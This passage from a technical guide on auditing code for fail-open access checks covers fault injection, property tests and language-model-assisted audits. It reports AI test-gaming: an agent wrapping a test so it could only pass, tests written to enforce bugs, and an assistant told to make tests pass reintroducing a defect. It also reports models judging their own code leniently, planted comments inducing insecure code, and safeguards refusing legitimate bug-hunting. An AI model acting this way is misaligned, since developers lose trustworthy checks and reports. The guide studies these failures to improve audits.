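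Tests can also miss a defect when an endpoint makes two checks. If a sound check rejects the request first, variant D behind it never runs and becomes dangerous only when someone reuses its function elsewhere. Testing the same property directly on the access functions covers this case.

### Forcing the failure

Fault injection means deliberately breaking one component to see how the rest of the system responds. The easiest way is to replace `policy.ask` with a fake that raises an error, but variant D calls a different function and would still reach the working service. A stand-in server that refuses connections or never responds affects every route to the policy service, including ones the auditor doesn't know about.

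Tests that simulate a missing response are slow because each affected request waits for the timeout. If half of the 100 requests to each endpoint wait two seconds, testing a service with 150 endpoints takes about four hours. Shortening the timeout in the test configuration solves this.

Shutting the policy service off completely also misses some defects. Suppose an endpoint exports several records at once:

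```python
allowed = False
for record in records:
    try:
        allowed = policy.ask(user, "export", record) == "allow"
    except PolicyServiceError:
        log.warning("Policy service failed")
    if allowed:
        export(record)
```

If every call fails, `allowed` stays `False` and nothing leaks. But if the service allows one record and then fails on the next, `allowed` is still `True` from the previous iteration, and the second record goes out unchecked. To find this bug, the generator has to vary the number of records and choose which call fails. The first failing case might have 17 records with the failure at the twelfth call. Shrinking would reduce it to two records with the failure at the second call, which makes the leftover value fairly easy to identify as the cause.

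The same technique also helps determine the extent of cause. The auditor can make the database reject every write and test that no endpoint reports success, which would catch the function that reports a rejected medication dose as saved.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a defect shows itself in a randomly generated test with probability p. One test misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all miss it with probability:

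(1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per test (p) | Missed after 100 tests | After 1,000 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.003% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

As a rule of thumb, 3/p tests bring the chance of a miss down to about 5%.

If the policy service fails for one request in a million, the bottom row is roughly the hospital's position without fault injection. Many test environments are worse because they replace the service with a stand-in that always answers, so p is zero and no number of tests will find the defect. With forced failures, variant A leaks on every valid request that meets a refused connection, so a handful of tests is enough to find it. The remaining tests are for rarer defects, such as one that affects only restricted records.

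The formula also shows why the test above goes through the endpoints one by one. If Hypothesis picked one of 150 endpoints at random for each of 100 tests, any given endpoint would have a 51% chance of never being tested.

An auditor doesn't know p, so the formula can't give the chance that a particular defect remains. But a defect with a p of 1 in 1,000 or more would probably have made at least one of 3,000 tests fail. The value of p depends on the generator. If `users()` only creates people with one role, a defect that affects people with two roles has a p of zero, however many tests run.

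### When nobody has stated the correct answer

The hospital's rule gives a definite answer for one situation, but often nobody has written down what the output should be. No document lists the patients that a search for "Smith" should return to a particular nurse. A test can still compare results with each other:

| Type of oracle | What it compares | Example for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | One result with a stated rule | No answer from the policy service, no access |
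| Differential | Two implementations given the same input | The old and new versions return the same records while the policy service is working |
| Metamorphic | Two runs whose inputs differ in a known way | A search reveals no more when the policy service is silent than when it answers "deny" |

The metamorphic test in the last row is particularly useful for an audit because the auditor doesn't need to know what a refusal looks like at each endpoint. A refusal could be an error page, an empty list or a list with names blacked out.

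Differential testing can find bugs even in mature software. Naziri and colleagues describe a test that compared the database ArangoDB's function for replacing text with Python's. The results differed when the original text was empty, where ArangoDB returned nothing and gave a warning, and the developers merged a fix the next day. But differential testing can miss a mistake that both implementations share. If the old and new versions of the hospital's service both fail open, their results match and the test passes. Rewriting a function with the same assistant is therefore a poor way to get a second implementation.

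### Property tests written by an AI agent

Writing properties and generators takes time, and an AI agent can do much of it. In the largest early trial, *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4.1 was run on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties, wrote and ran Hypothesis tests, and decided whether each failure was a real bug. It tested one function, from a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service, that splits a dictionary into chunks. The property was that the chunks should add up to the original, but the function kept returning the first chunk.

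The agent produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 and judged 56% valid and 32% both valid and worth reporting. Model fees came to $5.56 per report, or $9.93 per valid bug by their calculation. By the same arithmetic, a bug worth reporting cost about $17. These figures are probably too low, because the 50 reports came from the 80% that Claude had scored highest. They also leave out people's time. In a later phase, Maaz and colleagues had expert reviewers check the most serious reports, which took an hour per bug on average.

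Naziri and colleagues gave a lightly adapted version of the same agent to Claude Opus 5 and moved it to harder targets, ten programs that include the database PostgreSQL, the compiler Clang and the login program OpenSSH. They filed 180 bug reports:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed as new | 65 |
| Confirmed, but others had already reported them | 44 |
| Rejected | 3 |
| Awaiting a decision | 68 |

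Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions. The rest, such as an access check that fails open, gave wrong results, which a tool that detects only crashes would miss.

The low number of rejections reflects careful filtering more than accurate tests. A model discarded false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced every bug before reporting it. In a separate run without that filter, they examined 30 distinct test failures, and only nine were real faults. Writing the tests for that run cost $671 for 300 features, or about $2.20 per feature. The bug hunt found 0.09 new confirmed bugs per feature. At that cost per feature, each bug would cost roughly $25 in model fees, and probably more because the bug-hunting sessions ran longer.

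An auditor can try this easily, since the Hypothesis project has published the agent as a command for Claude Code. But the agent's passing tests need as much scrutiny as its failing ones. In one run that Maaz and colleagues describe, the agent had wrapped a whole test in a block that caught every error, so the test could only pass. The agent noticed, removed the block, and found a bug. In another run, which Naziri and colleagues describe, the agent reported a failure in the machine-learning library PyTorch, but its final test no longer generated the input that caused it, so an auditor who kept only the final tests would have missed the bug.

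### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

The greater danger is that a test encodes the same misunderstanding as the code. Suppose a developer asks the hospital's assistant to write tests for `can_read_record`. The assistant reads the handler, takes `return True` to be intentional, and writes a test checking that a doctor can read a record while the policy service is down. The test passes and makes the defect look like a requirement.

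*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measures how seeing faulty code affects the tests a model writes. Five models wrote tests for faulty Python programs that models had written. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code, and 25% when it saw only the task description in a fresh conversation. Both rates are low partly because the study deliberately used faults that few of the reference tests exposed.

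Tests based on both the task description and the code caught only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests based on the code alone, so the models seem to have relied on the code once they could see it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't close the gap either. Line coverage, the usual measure, didn't show which tests were worse, since most test suites ran over 95% of the program's lines. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) likewise warns that coverage measured on faulty code is a weak indicator of whether the tests will catch the fault.

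The effect also appears in real projects. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, gave 11 models 318 methods from Java projects, each in a faulty and a fixed version, and ran the resulting tests on both:

| What the model saw | Tests that expose the bug | Tests that assert the bug is correct |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty method | 2.98% | 3.84% |
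| The faulty method and a description of its purpose | 3.17% | 3.80% |
| The description alone | 4.50% | 2.69% |
| The fixed method | 8.51% | 0.46% |

When shown the faulty method, the models wrote more tests that enforced the buggy behavior than tests that exposed it. More capable models may not be safer. The models that wrote the most bug-finding tests from fixed code also wrote the most bug-enforcing tests from faulty code, perhaps because they follow the code they see more closely.

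The same models wrote the descriptions in the middle rows after reading the faulty code, so some descriptions included the bug. Even so, hiding the code raised the average number of methods with at least one bug-finding test from 45 to 73.

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) found that models were misled less by their own faulty code than by faulty code from elsewhere, so a model may not be especially likely to miss faults in code it wrote. If that still holds, switching to a different model won't solve the problem if that model also reads the code before writing the tests.

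Konstantinou and colleagues used mostly small models, and Zhao and colleagues used models that are now old, but newer agents make the same mistake. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) studied 249 runs in which agents had submitted wrong code for engineering calculations. In 28.5% of them, the agent's tests shared an error with its code. Inadequate coverage of the task was much more common, at 73.1%. This suggests that the hospital's assistant is more likely to have written no test for a silent policy service than a wrong one. Either way, its passing tests are weak evidence that the code is correct. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) also found that agents' own tests barely lower the chance of a missed mistake.

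Hamdi and colleagues then had one agent write the code and another write tests from the specification. The second agent could run the program but not read its source. The researchers estimate that this pair would succeed in three out of three attempts on 88.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for the best agent working alone. But the pair used different models from the agents that worked alone, so separating the two jobs may not explain all of the improvement.

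### Taking the property from the specification

These results favour writing properties from a statement of what the software should do, without looking at the code. But nobody at the hospital wrote the rule down, and an agent can't fill that gap by reading more carefully. The agent that Maaz and colleagues built tests only properties with explicit support in the code's comments, its documentation or the way other code uses it. If the assistant also wrote a comment above `can_read_record` saying it allows access during outages, the agent would have good reason to test that it does.

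Naziri and colleagues found that 78% of the agent's properties came from documentation. This is reassuring for PostgreSQL, which has a long-established manual, but less reassuring for a service whose assistant wrote both the code and the documentation.

Someone at the hospital therefore has to decide what should happen when the policy service doesn't respond. Refusing every request may be wrong, since an emergency department might need access during an outage. Maaz and colleagues encountered a similar ambiguity when they reported that a Python function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use a different calendar. If the hospital wants an emergency exception, the property should include it, for example by allowing access only to emergency staff and only with an entry in the audit log.

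Once a person has written the rule, an assistant can reasonably write the generators and the stand-in server. It should work from the rule and the list of endpoints, without the access functions in its context. Before trusting a pass, the auditor should run the test on the unfixed code and confirm that it fails for all four known variants.

The existing tests are worth searching separately, because a test that expects access to be granted after a `PolicyServiceError` identifies a function that fails open. That test will fail once someone fixes the function, and an AI assistant told to make all the tests pass may then reintroduce the defect.

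## Using language models to judge each candidate

A test can check only the code it runs. Someone has to read the rest, which takes people too long in a very large codebase. A language model can do most of this reading, and it can apply a rule written in plain English to code that no search pattern would match.

A model-assisted audit has five steps:

1. An ordinary tool lists every candidate. At the hospital, a structural search returns the 200 functions that consult the policy service.
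2. A program gathers the code needed to judge each candidate, such as the function and the helpers it calls.
3. The model receives this code with a written rule and answers whether the code breaks it.
4. The program records every answer, and every case where no answer came.
5. A test or a person confirms the flagged functions.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. The database company Materialize warns in *Finding Bugs using LLMs* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards against hacking can also block requests to find bugs in one's own software. A program that looks only for the word "yes" would record such a refusal as a finding that the code does not contain the defect. A long audit will also be interrupted at some point. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found that large audits need software around the model to save progress, resume and remove duplicate reports.

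### Why an ordinary tool should make the list

Agents asked to find every instance of a defect in a repository tend to stop long before they have read everything. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) took 20 repositories as they stood at the start of 2025 and collected the 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents asked to audit a whole repository reported only a handful of findings and recovered under 1% of those bugs. Splitting each repository into small groups of files and giving each group to a separate session raised recall about tenfold.

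*Antaeus* (2026) describes the same problem in a search for security flaws. Agents examined only some of the functions, even when given a ranked list. The ranking led them to examine more functions, but they still stopped before reaching the faulty ones and produced more false alarms.

The recall of the whole audit is the product of the recall of its steps:

recall of the audit = recall of the list × recall of the judging × recall of the confirmation

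The hospital's list includes 38 of the 40 defects, or 95%. If the model flags 86% of the faulty functions it reads and the confirmation step drops none of them, the audit finds 0.95 × 0.86 = 82% of the defects, or about 33. An agent that opens only half of the relevant functions can't be expected to find much more than half of the defects, however well it judges the functions it reads.

Judging code can be easier than finding the right code to judge. AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, isolated the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Its paper *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models it tried, including very small ones, then detected the main example, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Isolating the code is hard when nobody knows what the flaw looks like, but in an audit that starts from a seed defect, a structural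 search can do much of the isolating.

### BugStone: from one fix to 22,568 flags

*One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents BugStone, a tool for finding other instances of an already fixed bug. BugStone uses a language model to judge each candidate, whereas KNighter uses one to write a checker.

One BugStone example starts with a fix from 2016. The kernel macro `create_singlethread_workqueue` sets up a queue of tasks and returns an empty value if memory runs out. A network driver used the result without checking it, which could crash the system. BugStone removes email addresses and other clutter from the fix and adds the full text of the function the developer changed. A model uses this to write a one-sentence rule that the result must be checked before use. An ordinary analyser then finds 197 places that call the macro, and BugStone sends the model the rule and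 the function around each call.

The model flagged 10 of the 197 candidates. The researchers read those 10 and found that four broke the rule, three of them in the same way as the original bug. Kernel developers had already fixed this mistake 16 times, one or a few places at a time.

Wu and colleagues checked the full kernel against 135 rules drawn from past fixes. Most of the rules require code to check whether a function has failed, or to clean up properly after an error. The analyser listed 148,664 candidates, and the model, Llama 4, flagged 22,568 of them. The researchers reviewed a random sample of 400 flags by hand and judged 246 valid, a precision of 61.5%. Among the valid flags, 80 could leak memory or other resources, 85 were type errors and 22 could make the kernel follow an invalid pointer.

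A later version of *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* adds results from 100 leading Python projects, including several critical flaws that let an attacker run commands.

### Why precision fell from 92% to 62%

On a prepared dataset, the same model and the same kind of rule had reached 92.2% precision and 85.8% recall. That dataset contained 770 pieces of faulty code and the corrected version of each, so half of the code was faulty. The model therefore flagged about 86% of the faulty code and 7.3% of the correct code.

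Correct code is much more common in the kernel. Suppose one candidate in ten is faulty and the model makes errors at the same rates. Out of 1,000 candidates:

| | Candidates | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 100 | 86% | 86 |
| Correct | 900 | 7.3% | 66 |
| All | 1,000 | 15.2% | 152 |

Precision would then be 86/152, or 57%. The share flagged would be 15.2%, the same as in the kernel run (22,568 of 148,664). The rarity of faulty code is therefore enough to explain the whole gap, even if the model judged the kernel as well as it judged the dataset.

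The worked example also fits the dataset figures, which imply that the model flags about 2.6% of correct code for rules about checking a result. That rate predicts five false alarms among the 193 call sites not found to be faulty, and there were six. Precision was only 40% because so few faulty calls remained. An auditor should expect precision to fall as a team fixes its defects, because the fixes remove true alarms but not false ones.

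Other differences affect the figure in both directions. Some kernel code breaks a rule safely. For example, one function didn't release memory after an error, but its callers did. Some start-up code ignores errors on purpose because its maintainers consider failure at that stage unlikely. On the other hand, Wu and colleagues counted a broken rule as valid without showing that the faulty line could run, so fewer than 61.5% of the flags may be bugs that matter in practice.

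The sample of 400 contains only flagged code, so it can't be used to measure what the model missed. On the dataset, the model missed about one in seven faulty functions, mostly long ones with several error paths.

### What such a run costs

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. The kernel run used 117 million input tokens and 99 million output tokens, or roughly 790 and 670 per candidate. At $0.11 per million tokens, which AISLE gives as the price of one small open model, the run would cost about $24. With a larger model at, say, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, it would cost 117 × $5 + 99 × $25 = $3,060. A model that reasons at length before answering would cost more, because providers normally charge for the reasoning as output.

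Gathering more code for each candidate also costs more. BugScope, a system built by Guo and colleagues, cost $0.03 to $0.12 per candidate with older models. At those rates, judging the hospital's 200 functions would cost $6 to $24, and judging the kernel's 148,664 candidates would cost about $4,500 to $18,000.

People's time is the larger expense. Checking all 22,568 flags at five minutes each would take about 1,900 hours.

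### Giving the model enough code

BugStone sends only the function that contains the call. This is enough for variants A and B, but not for variant C, whose mistake is in two other files.

BugScope has a separate step for gathering code. It starts from a past bug report and has a model write further examples, some faulty and some correct. It uses these to derive instructions on where to start, which code to collect, when to stop, and what counts as evidence of a bug. For division by zero, it starts at each division and traces the divisor backwards. It can stop at a value from outside the program, which could be zero. For variant C, it would start at the value the access check returns, follow it back through `ask_or_default` to `POLICY_FALLBACK`, and stop at the word "allow". A last step rejects any reported bug that depends on an assumption the code doesn't support.

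Guo and colleagues tested each part on 33 known bugs:

| Set-up | Known bugs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| BugScope | 29 (88%) | 6 |
| Without the step that gathers code | 14 (42%) | 8 |
| Without the extra examples | 21 (64%) | 28 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 (42%) | 9 |

Claude Code received the same past bugs to learn from and could search the code. All the searches started in files known to contain a bug, so a real audit would probably have lower recall.

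In the Linux kernel, BugScope learned from seven past fixes and reached 91% precision, well above BugStone's. The extra code and the last step probably help, but the two systems used different models and looked for different bugs. Kernel maintainers had fixed or acknowledged only 12 of the 102 bugs when the paper came out. On six other large projects, precision was 77%.

### Auditing by inferred assumptions

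BugStone and BugScope both need a known bug to start from. An auditor who is looking into the extent of cause also wants to find mistakes that nobody has described yet. Liu and Böhme, who judged that 21 of 50 recent vulnerabilities fit no general pattern, built a tool called CREED for such cases. It gives a model one function and asks what the function does, what its developer must have assumed, whether that was reasonable, and when the assumption would fail. For variant D, the answers might be:

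| Question | Answer for `can_view_lab_result` |
|---|---|
| What does it do? | Shows a lab result unless the policy service answers "deny" |
| What did the developer assume? | The service always answers "allow" or "deny" |
| Is that reasonable? | No, because any service can fail |
| When does it fail? | When the call times out and returns `None` |

One of the 50 vulnerabilities was in a login function that gave the same error for an unknown email address and a wrong password, to keep attackers from finding out who had an account. But the function hashed the password, which is slow, only if the account existed, so attackers could still tell from the response time. CREED was the only one of five methods to find this flaw.

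CREED correctly explained 39 of the 50 flaws, including 15 of the 21 that fit no general pattern. The next best method, a plain request to a model that reasons before it answers, explained 34. Each method received the faulty function directly, so the test did not measure how well the methods could find it.

This method produces a lot of reports to read. CREED reported 310 possible flaws, about eight for each one the researchers were looking for. Many of the others were real too. When the researchers checked the first report for each function, 37 of 50 described a real flaw. In ten of the 13 false alarms, code elsewhere that CREED couldn't see already prevented the problem.

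Liu and Böhme also tried having other agents debate the reports and discard the weak ones. This cut the reading from about eight reports per flaw to fewer than three, but the number of flaws found fell from 39 to 18. That makes the debate step poorly suited to an audit meant to find every instance.

CREED also misses flaws that depend on an organisation's own rules. In one case, the model had no access to the rule that users who aren't allowed to download a file shouldn't be able to share it. It would also have no access to any emergency exception that the hospital hasn't written down.

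### Different answers on repeated runs

GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* recommends running its audit tool several times on the same code because the model's results can differ completely between runs. Results are more consistent when the model works through a fixed list of functions. In *Antaeus*, a system that checked every function with the relevant context found each confirmed flaw in over 85% of runs on average, compared with under 60% for agents that chose what to read.

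The auditor has to decide how to combine the runs. This table applies BugStone's error rates to the hospital's 38 faulty and 162 harmless functions, and assumes that each run is independent of the others:

| A function counts as flagged if | Faulty functions flagged | Harmless functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One run flags it | 33 | 12 |
| Any of three runs flags it | 38 | 33 |
| At least two of three runs flag it | 36 | 2 |
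| All three runs flag it | 24 | 0 |

In practice the gains are smaller because runs aren't independent. A model that is never shown `ask_or_default` is likely to clear variant C every time. Accepting a flag from any run still makes sense for the hospital, since reading 33 harmless functions takes less than three hours.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) measured this trade-off on general-purpose code. Repeated runs raised recall, and each equal gain added roughly the same number of false alarms. Combining models from different companies also raised recall but added more false alarms for the same gain. According to the paper, a recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate, the rule for combining runs and the wording of the task.

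Different models can find very different flaws in the same code. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on the same three open-source projects with the same surrounding software. Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, which reduced 446 findings to 121 possible flaws. Only one was found by all three models, and 100 came from a single model. But Echo asked for any vulnerability. Models that judge the same 200 functions against one rule should agree more often.

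### The wording of the request

Wu and colleagues tested six versions of the request on their dataset. They scored each pair of functions as correct only if the model flagged the faulty version and cleared the fixed one, which random guessing achieves 25% of the time. Three of the six models they tested scored as follows:

| What the request contains | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
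| Only the code and a request to find bugs | 22.0% | 17.3% | 37.3% |
| An earlier fix for the same kind of bug | 62.6% | 63.9% | 77.8% |
| A rule written by an expert | 69.4% | 72.8% | 79.9% |
| A rule written by a model from the fix | 71.4% | 79.1% | 83.1% |
| The model's rule and the fix | 71.3% | 77.0% | 84.1% |
| The model's rule, without the instruction to go line by line | 7.3% | 79.5% | 83.5% |

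Telling the model what to look for made by far the biggest difference. A rule also worked better than an example and needed less than half as much input. In the last row, removing one sentence made Llama 3.3 clear almost everything but didn't affect the larger models. These models are now old, so an auditor should repeat the comparison with the model they plan to use.

According to Wu and colleagues, a good rule includes the function that causes the problem, what the code must do about it, the harm that results if it doesn't, and where the rule applies. The hospital's rule could be: "If the policy service fails to respond, `policy.ask` raises an error and `policy.ask_with_timeout` returns `None`. The calling function must then refuse access, or the wrong person may see or change a record. This applies to every function that decides whether to grant access." The last sentence excludes `policy_service_is_down`,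 the harmless function that the Semgrep rule kept flagging.

BugStone prompts the model to answer "yes" if there must be a violation and "no" otherwise, so even doubtful cases get a definite answer. For an audit, it's better to allow a third answer, "cannot tell from this code", so that the program can gather more code and query the model again.

The scope of the question also has to match the code supplied. In one experiment from *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, the task description covered a whole problem while the code solved only one step of it. Some of the false alarms were about the missing steps.

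WorkOS, which sells login software, gave models a general request to look for security problems in code that contained a real flaw, and they didn't find it. Its engineers rewrote the instructions to spell out each step that a model had missed, until the models found the flaw fairly reliably. Instructions tuned on one flaw may fit only that flaw, so the hospital should hold back some variants for testing, as with a generated checker. *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that models detect fewer vulnerabilities when the request describes the code as free of bugs.

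### Frontier models in whole-repository audits

The most informative independent test from autumn 2026 is the one by Paina and colleagues, because it has a list of known bugs to compare with. These are some of their results after they had split the repositories into groups of files. The cost is for all 20 repositories, which contain about 1.1 million lines:

| Model and reasoning effort | Known bugs found | Findings reported | Cost |
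|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 20.8% | 8,285 | $1,185 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, very high | 17.3% | 6,636 | $131 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 15.2% | 5,019 | $73 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, medium | 9.8% | 3,867 | $493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 7.9% | 3,472 | $421 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 5.3% | 2,027 | $8 |

Models found more of the known bugs mainly by reporting more findings. No more than 8.1% of any model's findings matched a known bug, but most of the rest were also real bugs. A panel of models had to demonstrate each bug by running the code, and it confirmed about 85% of the findings it could decide on. The researchers graded 180 findings themselves and agreed with 93% of the panel's clear verdicts.

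The agents found many genuine bugs, but most were not the ones the maintainers went on to fix. Wrong arithmetic and comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Inputs that the code failed to handle fully made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. A function that doesn't allow for a missing reply seems closer to this second category, which is another reason to give the model a specific rule.

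These figures probably underestimate recall for an audit that starts from a seed, because the agents had to look for every kind of bug at once. Also, by the end of the year, a stronger model was available than any in the table.

Companies' own reports mostly give the number of bugs found. A ProPublica article republished on Techdirt's *bug hunting* page describes an internal Microsoft presentation that said Claude Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in the company's SharePoint software in April 2026. OpenUK, an industry body, cites Anthropic's estimate that its tools had found 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Such totals show that the models can find real flaws on a large scale, but not what share of the flaws they found, because nobody knows how many there were.

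Companies also disagree about how much setup a model needs. OpenAI's Codex Security first analyses the repository and writes a description of what the system does and where it could be attacked, according to OpenAI's *codex security now in research preview*. Users can edit this description, so the hospital could add its missing rule. But Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models to find bugs that break a program's unwritten rules, and the simplest worked best. An auditor could start with a plain request for each candidate and add steps only if those steps find more of the known variants.

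### Confirming the flags

Confirming candidates is becoming the bottleneck. The Microsoft presentation described bugs arriving faster than engineers could fix them, and OpenUK notes that GitHub received more vulnerability reports in spring 2026 than it could review.

Running the code is the quickest way to settle many flags. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes an open-source system that splits up a codebase, has a model look for flaws, challenges the results and then tests them on the running program. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* proposes making the model write down its assumptions about the code and testing those with generated inputs. This would also help check code that the model has cleared. If a model clears `can_view_lab_result` because it assumes that `policy.ask_with_timeout` always returns an answer, one test with a policy service that never responds would disprove that assumption.

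A mathematical proof gives more certainty than any number of tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A proof covers only the stated property, so the hospital would still have to write its rule first.

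People are useful for more than the final check. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the login company's scan of its own code worked best when experts and agents learned from each other. At the hospital, a reviewer who notices that several false alarms involve the same safe helper function can add that fact to the rule and rerun the judging for a few dollars.

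A flag can be correct even if a test fails to confirm it, because an earlier check that works correctly can keep the test from exposing the defect. Someone should read these unconfirmed flags before dismissing them.

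## How well models find mistakes in their own and each other's code

In a 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*). The engineering publication LeadDev ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Of the respondents, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-written code before it joins the main codebase, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. Verifying flags removes false alarms but can't catch defects the AI reviewer missed.

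An auditor therefore needs to know how much to trust a clean verdict, a reviewer's statement that a piece of code does not contain the defect. This may depend on which model reviews the code. Same-model review uses the model that wrote the code, in either the same conversation or a new one, while cross-model review uses a different model.

Even without any intent to deceive, a model reviewing code written by the same model can miss mistakes for two reasons. It may lack the knowledge needed to see the mistake, or it may treat the code as its own and judge it leniently. Changing the reviewer or starting a new conversation should reduce this leniency. If the problem is missing knowledge, a different model may lack it too, and a new conversation won't help unless someone supplies it.

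### Mistakes that every model misses

Zietsman (2026) tested for missing knowledge by planting one bug in each of 15 short Python functions and asking models to review them without a specification. Five of the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as getting the century rule wrong in a leap-year function, and Claude found all five in every run. The other ten broke conventions of specialised fields, and their detection rates ranged from 100% to zero.

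Four review tools, built on models from three families, each reviewed five of these specialised functions five times. One function broke a hospital record-keeping rule that a code for the external cause of an injury can't be the patient's main diagnosis. No tool caught this error in any run. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap every time, while Claude never did. Claude's reviews gave the swapped figures as the official rule, so a confident explanation is weak evidence that the code is right.

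These experiments are tiny, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test a hypothesis. In one experiment, though, the functions' original descriptions happened to state the conventions, and Zietsman had to remove them because the reviewer could find the bugs by comparing the code with the description. This is another reason to give any reviewer a written rule, whichever model it is.

At the hospital, missing knowledge is probably only part of the problem. Failing open is a well-known security mistake, so most models should be able to explain what is wrong with variant A. But changing the reviewer won't reveal an emergency exception that nobody has written down.

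### Leniency towards code in the same conversation

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested leniency by holding the code fixed and changing how it reached the reviewer. Self-attribution bias is their name for a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model took it. They compared three arrangements across ten models:

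- **Same turn.** The model writes a patch and rates it within one response.
- **Previous turn.** The patch appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **New conversation.** The user supplies the patch as material to review, with no sign that the model wrote it.

One set of tasks used real software issues, where a test suite shows whether a patch works. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, it scored a random working patch higher than a random failing one 99% of the time. This figure fell to 92% when the patch was in a previous turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when the patch and the rating were in the same turn. It stayed at 99% when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in those two formats. GPT-5's ratings of its own failing patches rose more than its ratings of working ones, so an audit that relied on them could miss more failures.

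To get insecure patches, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the repositories that told the model to write insecure code, and kept only the patches where it did. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work.

Just telling a model "you wrote this" typically had an effect of less than half a point on a ten-point scale. Allowing more reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. The bias comes mostly from the layout of the conversation, so an auditor can easily avoid it by pasting the code into a new one. This is a good reason never to ask the session that wrote `can_read_record` whether the function is correct. The experiments used short conversations and models that are now old, so the size of the effect in a long session with a current assistant is uncertain.

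The bias is also easy to overlook, because testing a reviewer on other people's code doesn't measure how well it checks its own work in the same session.

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, June 2026) found no such bias in a different task. Four mid-tier models wrote texts that had to follow simple instructions, such as using only capital letters. A program confirmed that a draft broke an instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it. Then either the model that wrote the draft, in its original conversation, or another model, in a new one, decided whether to accept the edit. Over 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 12.9 points fewer rejections by the models that wrote the drafts to 2.7 points more.

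This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because Guey and Bougault can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points, the models they used for comparison varied widely in strictness, and the texts weren't code. Still, the two results are compatible, since Khullar and colleagues asked models to notice a fault unaided, while Guey and Bougault showed them a specific correction. Developers who take a concrete fix back to the assistant will probably meet little resistance, but they have more reason to doubt its answer when they only ask whether anything is wrong.

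### Recognisable style

Starting a new conversation removes the implication that the model wrote the code, but the model may still recognise the code as its own. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that models were more likely to favour a wrong answer when they could identify it as their own, with a correlation of 0.63.

Much of models' apparent preference for their own code seems to be a preference for a certain style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models chose between two unlabelled solutions to the same problem. Claude Haiku preferred its own solution to DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also preferred Claude's about 64% of the time. Part of the remaining gap came from docstrings, the short descriptions at the top of functions. When only one solution had a docstring, Claude picked it 84% of the time. After the researchers put all the code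 into a uniform style, no significant self-preference remained.

An auditor can do something similar by running a formatter and stripping the assistant's comments before review. At the hospital, this would also remove any comment that describes open access during an outage as intentional. The request should include the hospital's own rule instead.

### Ten models on finished code

Cuadron and Gupta used BOBA-BENCH to measure how well models review code that ten agents had submitted as finished work on real Python projects. The original developers' tests, which the agents never saw, showed which submissions were wrong. Each agent contributed 109 wrong implementations, each paired with a correct one that the same agent wrote for the same request.

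All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations. Every review began in a fresh environment without any record of the author, and the reviewer could write and run its own tests. The models were right 53% of the time, where tossing a coin would give 50%. These are six of the ten:

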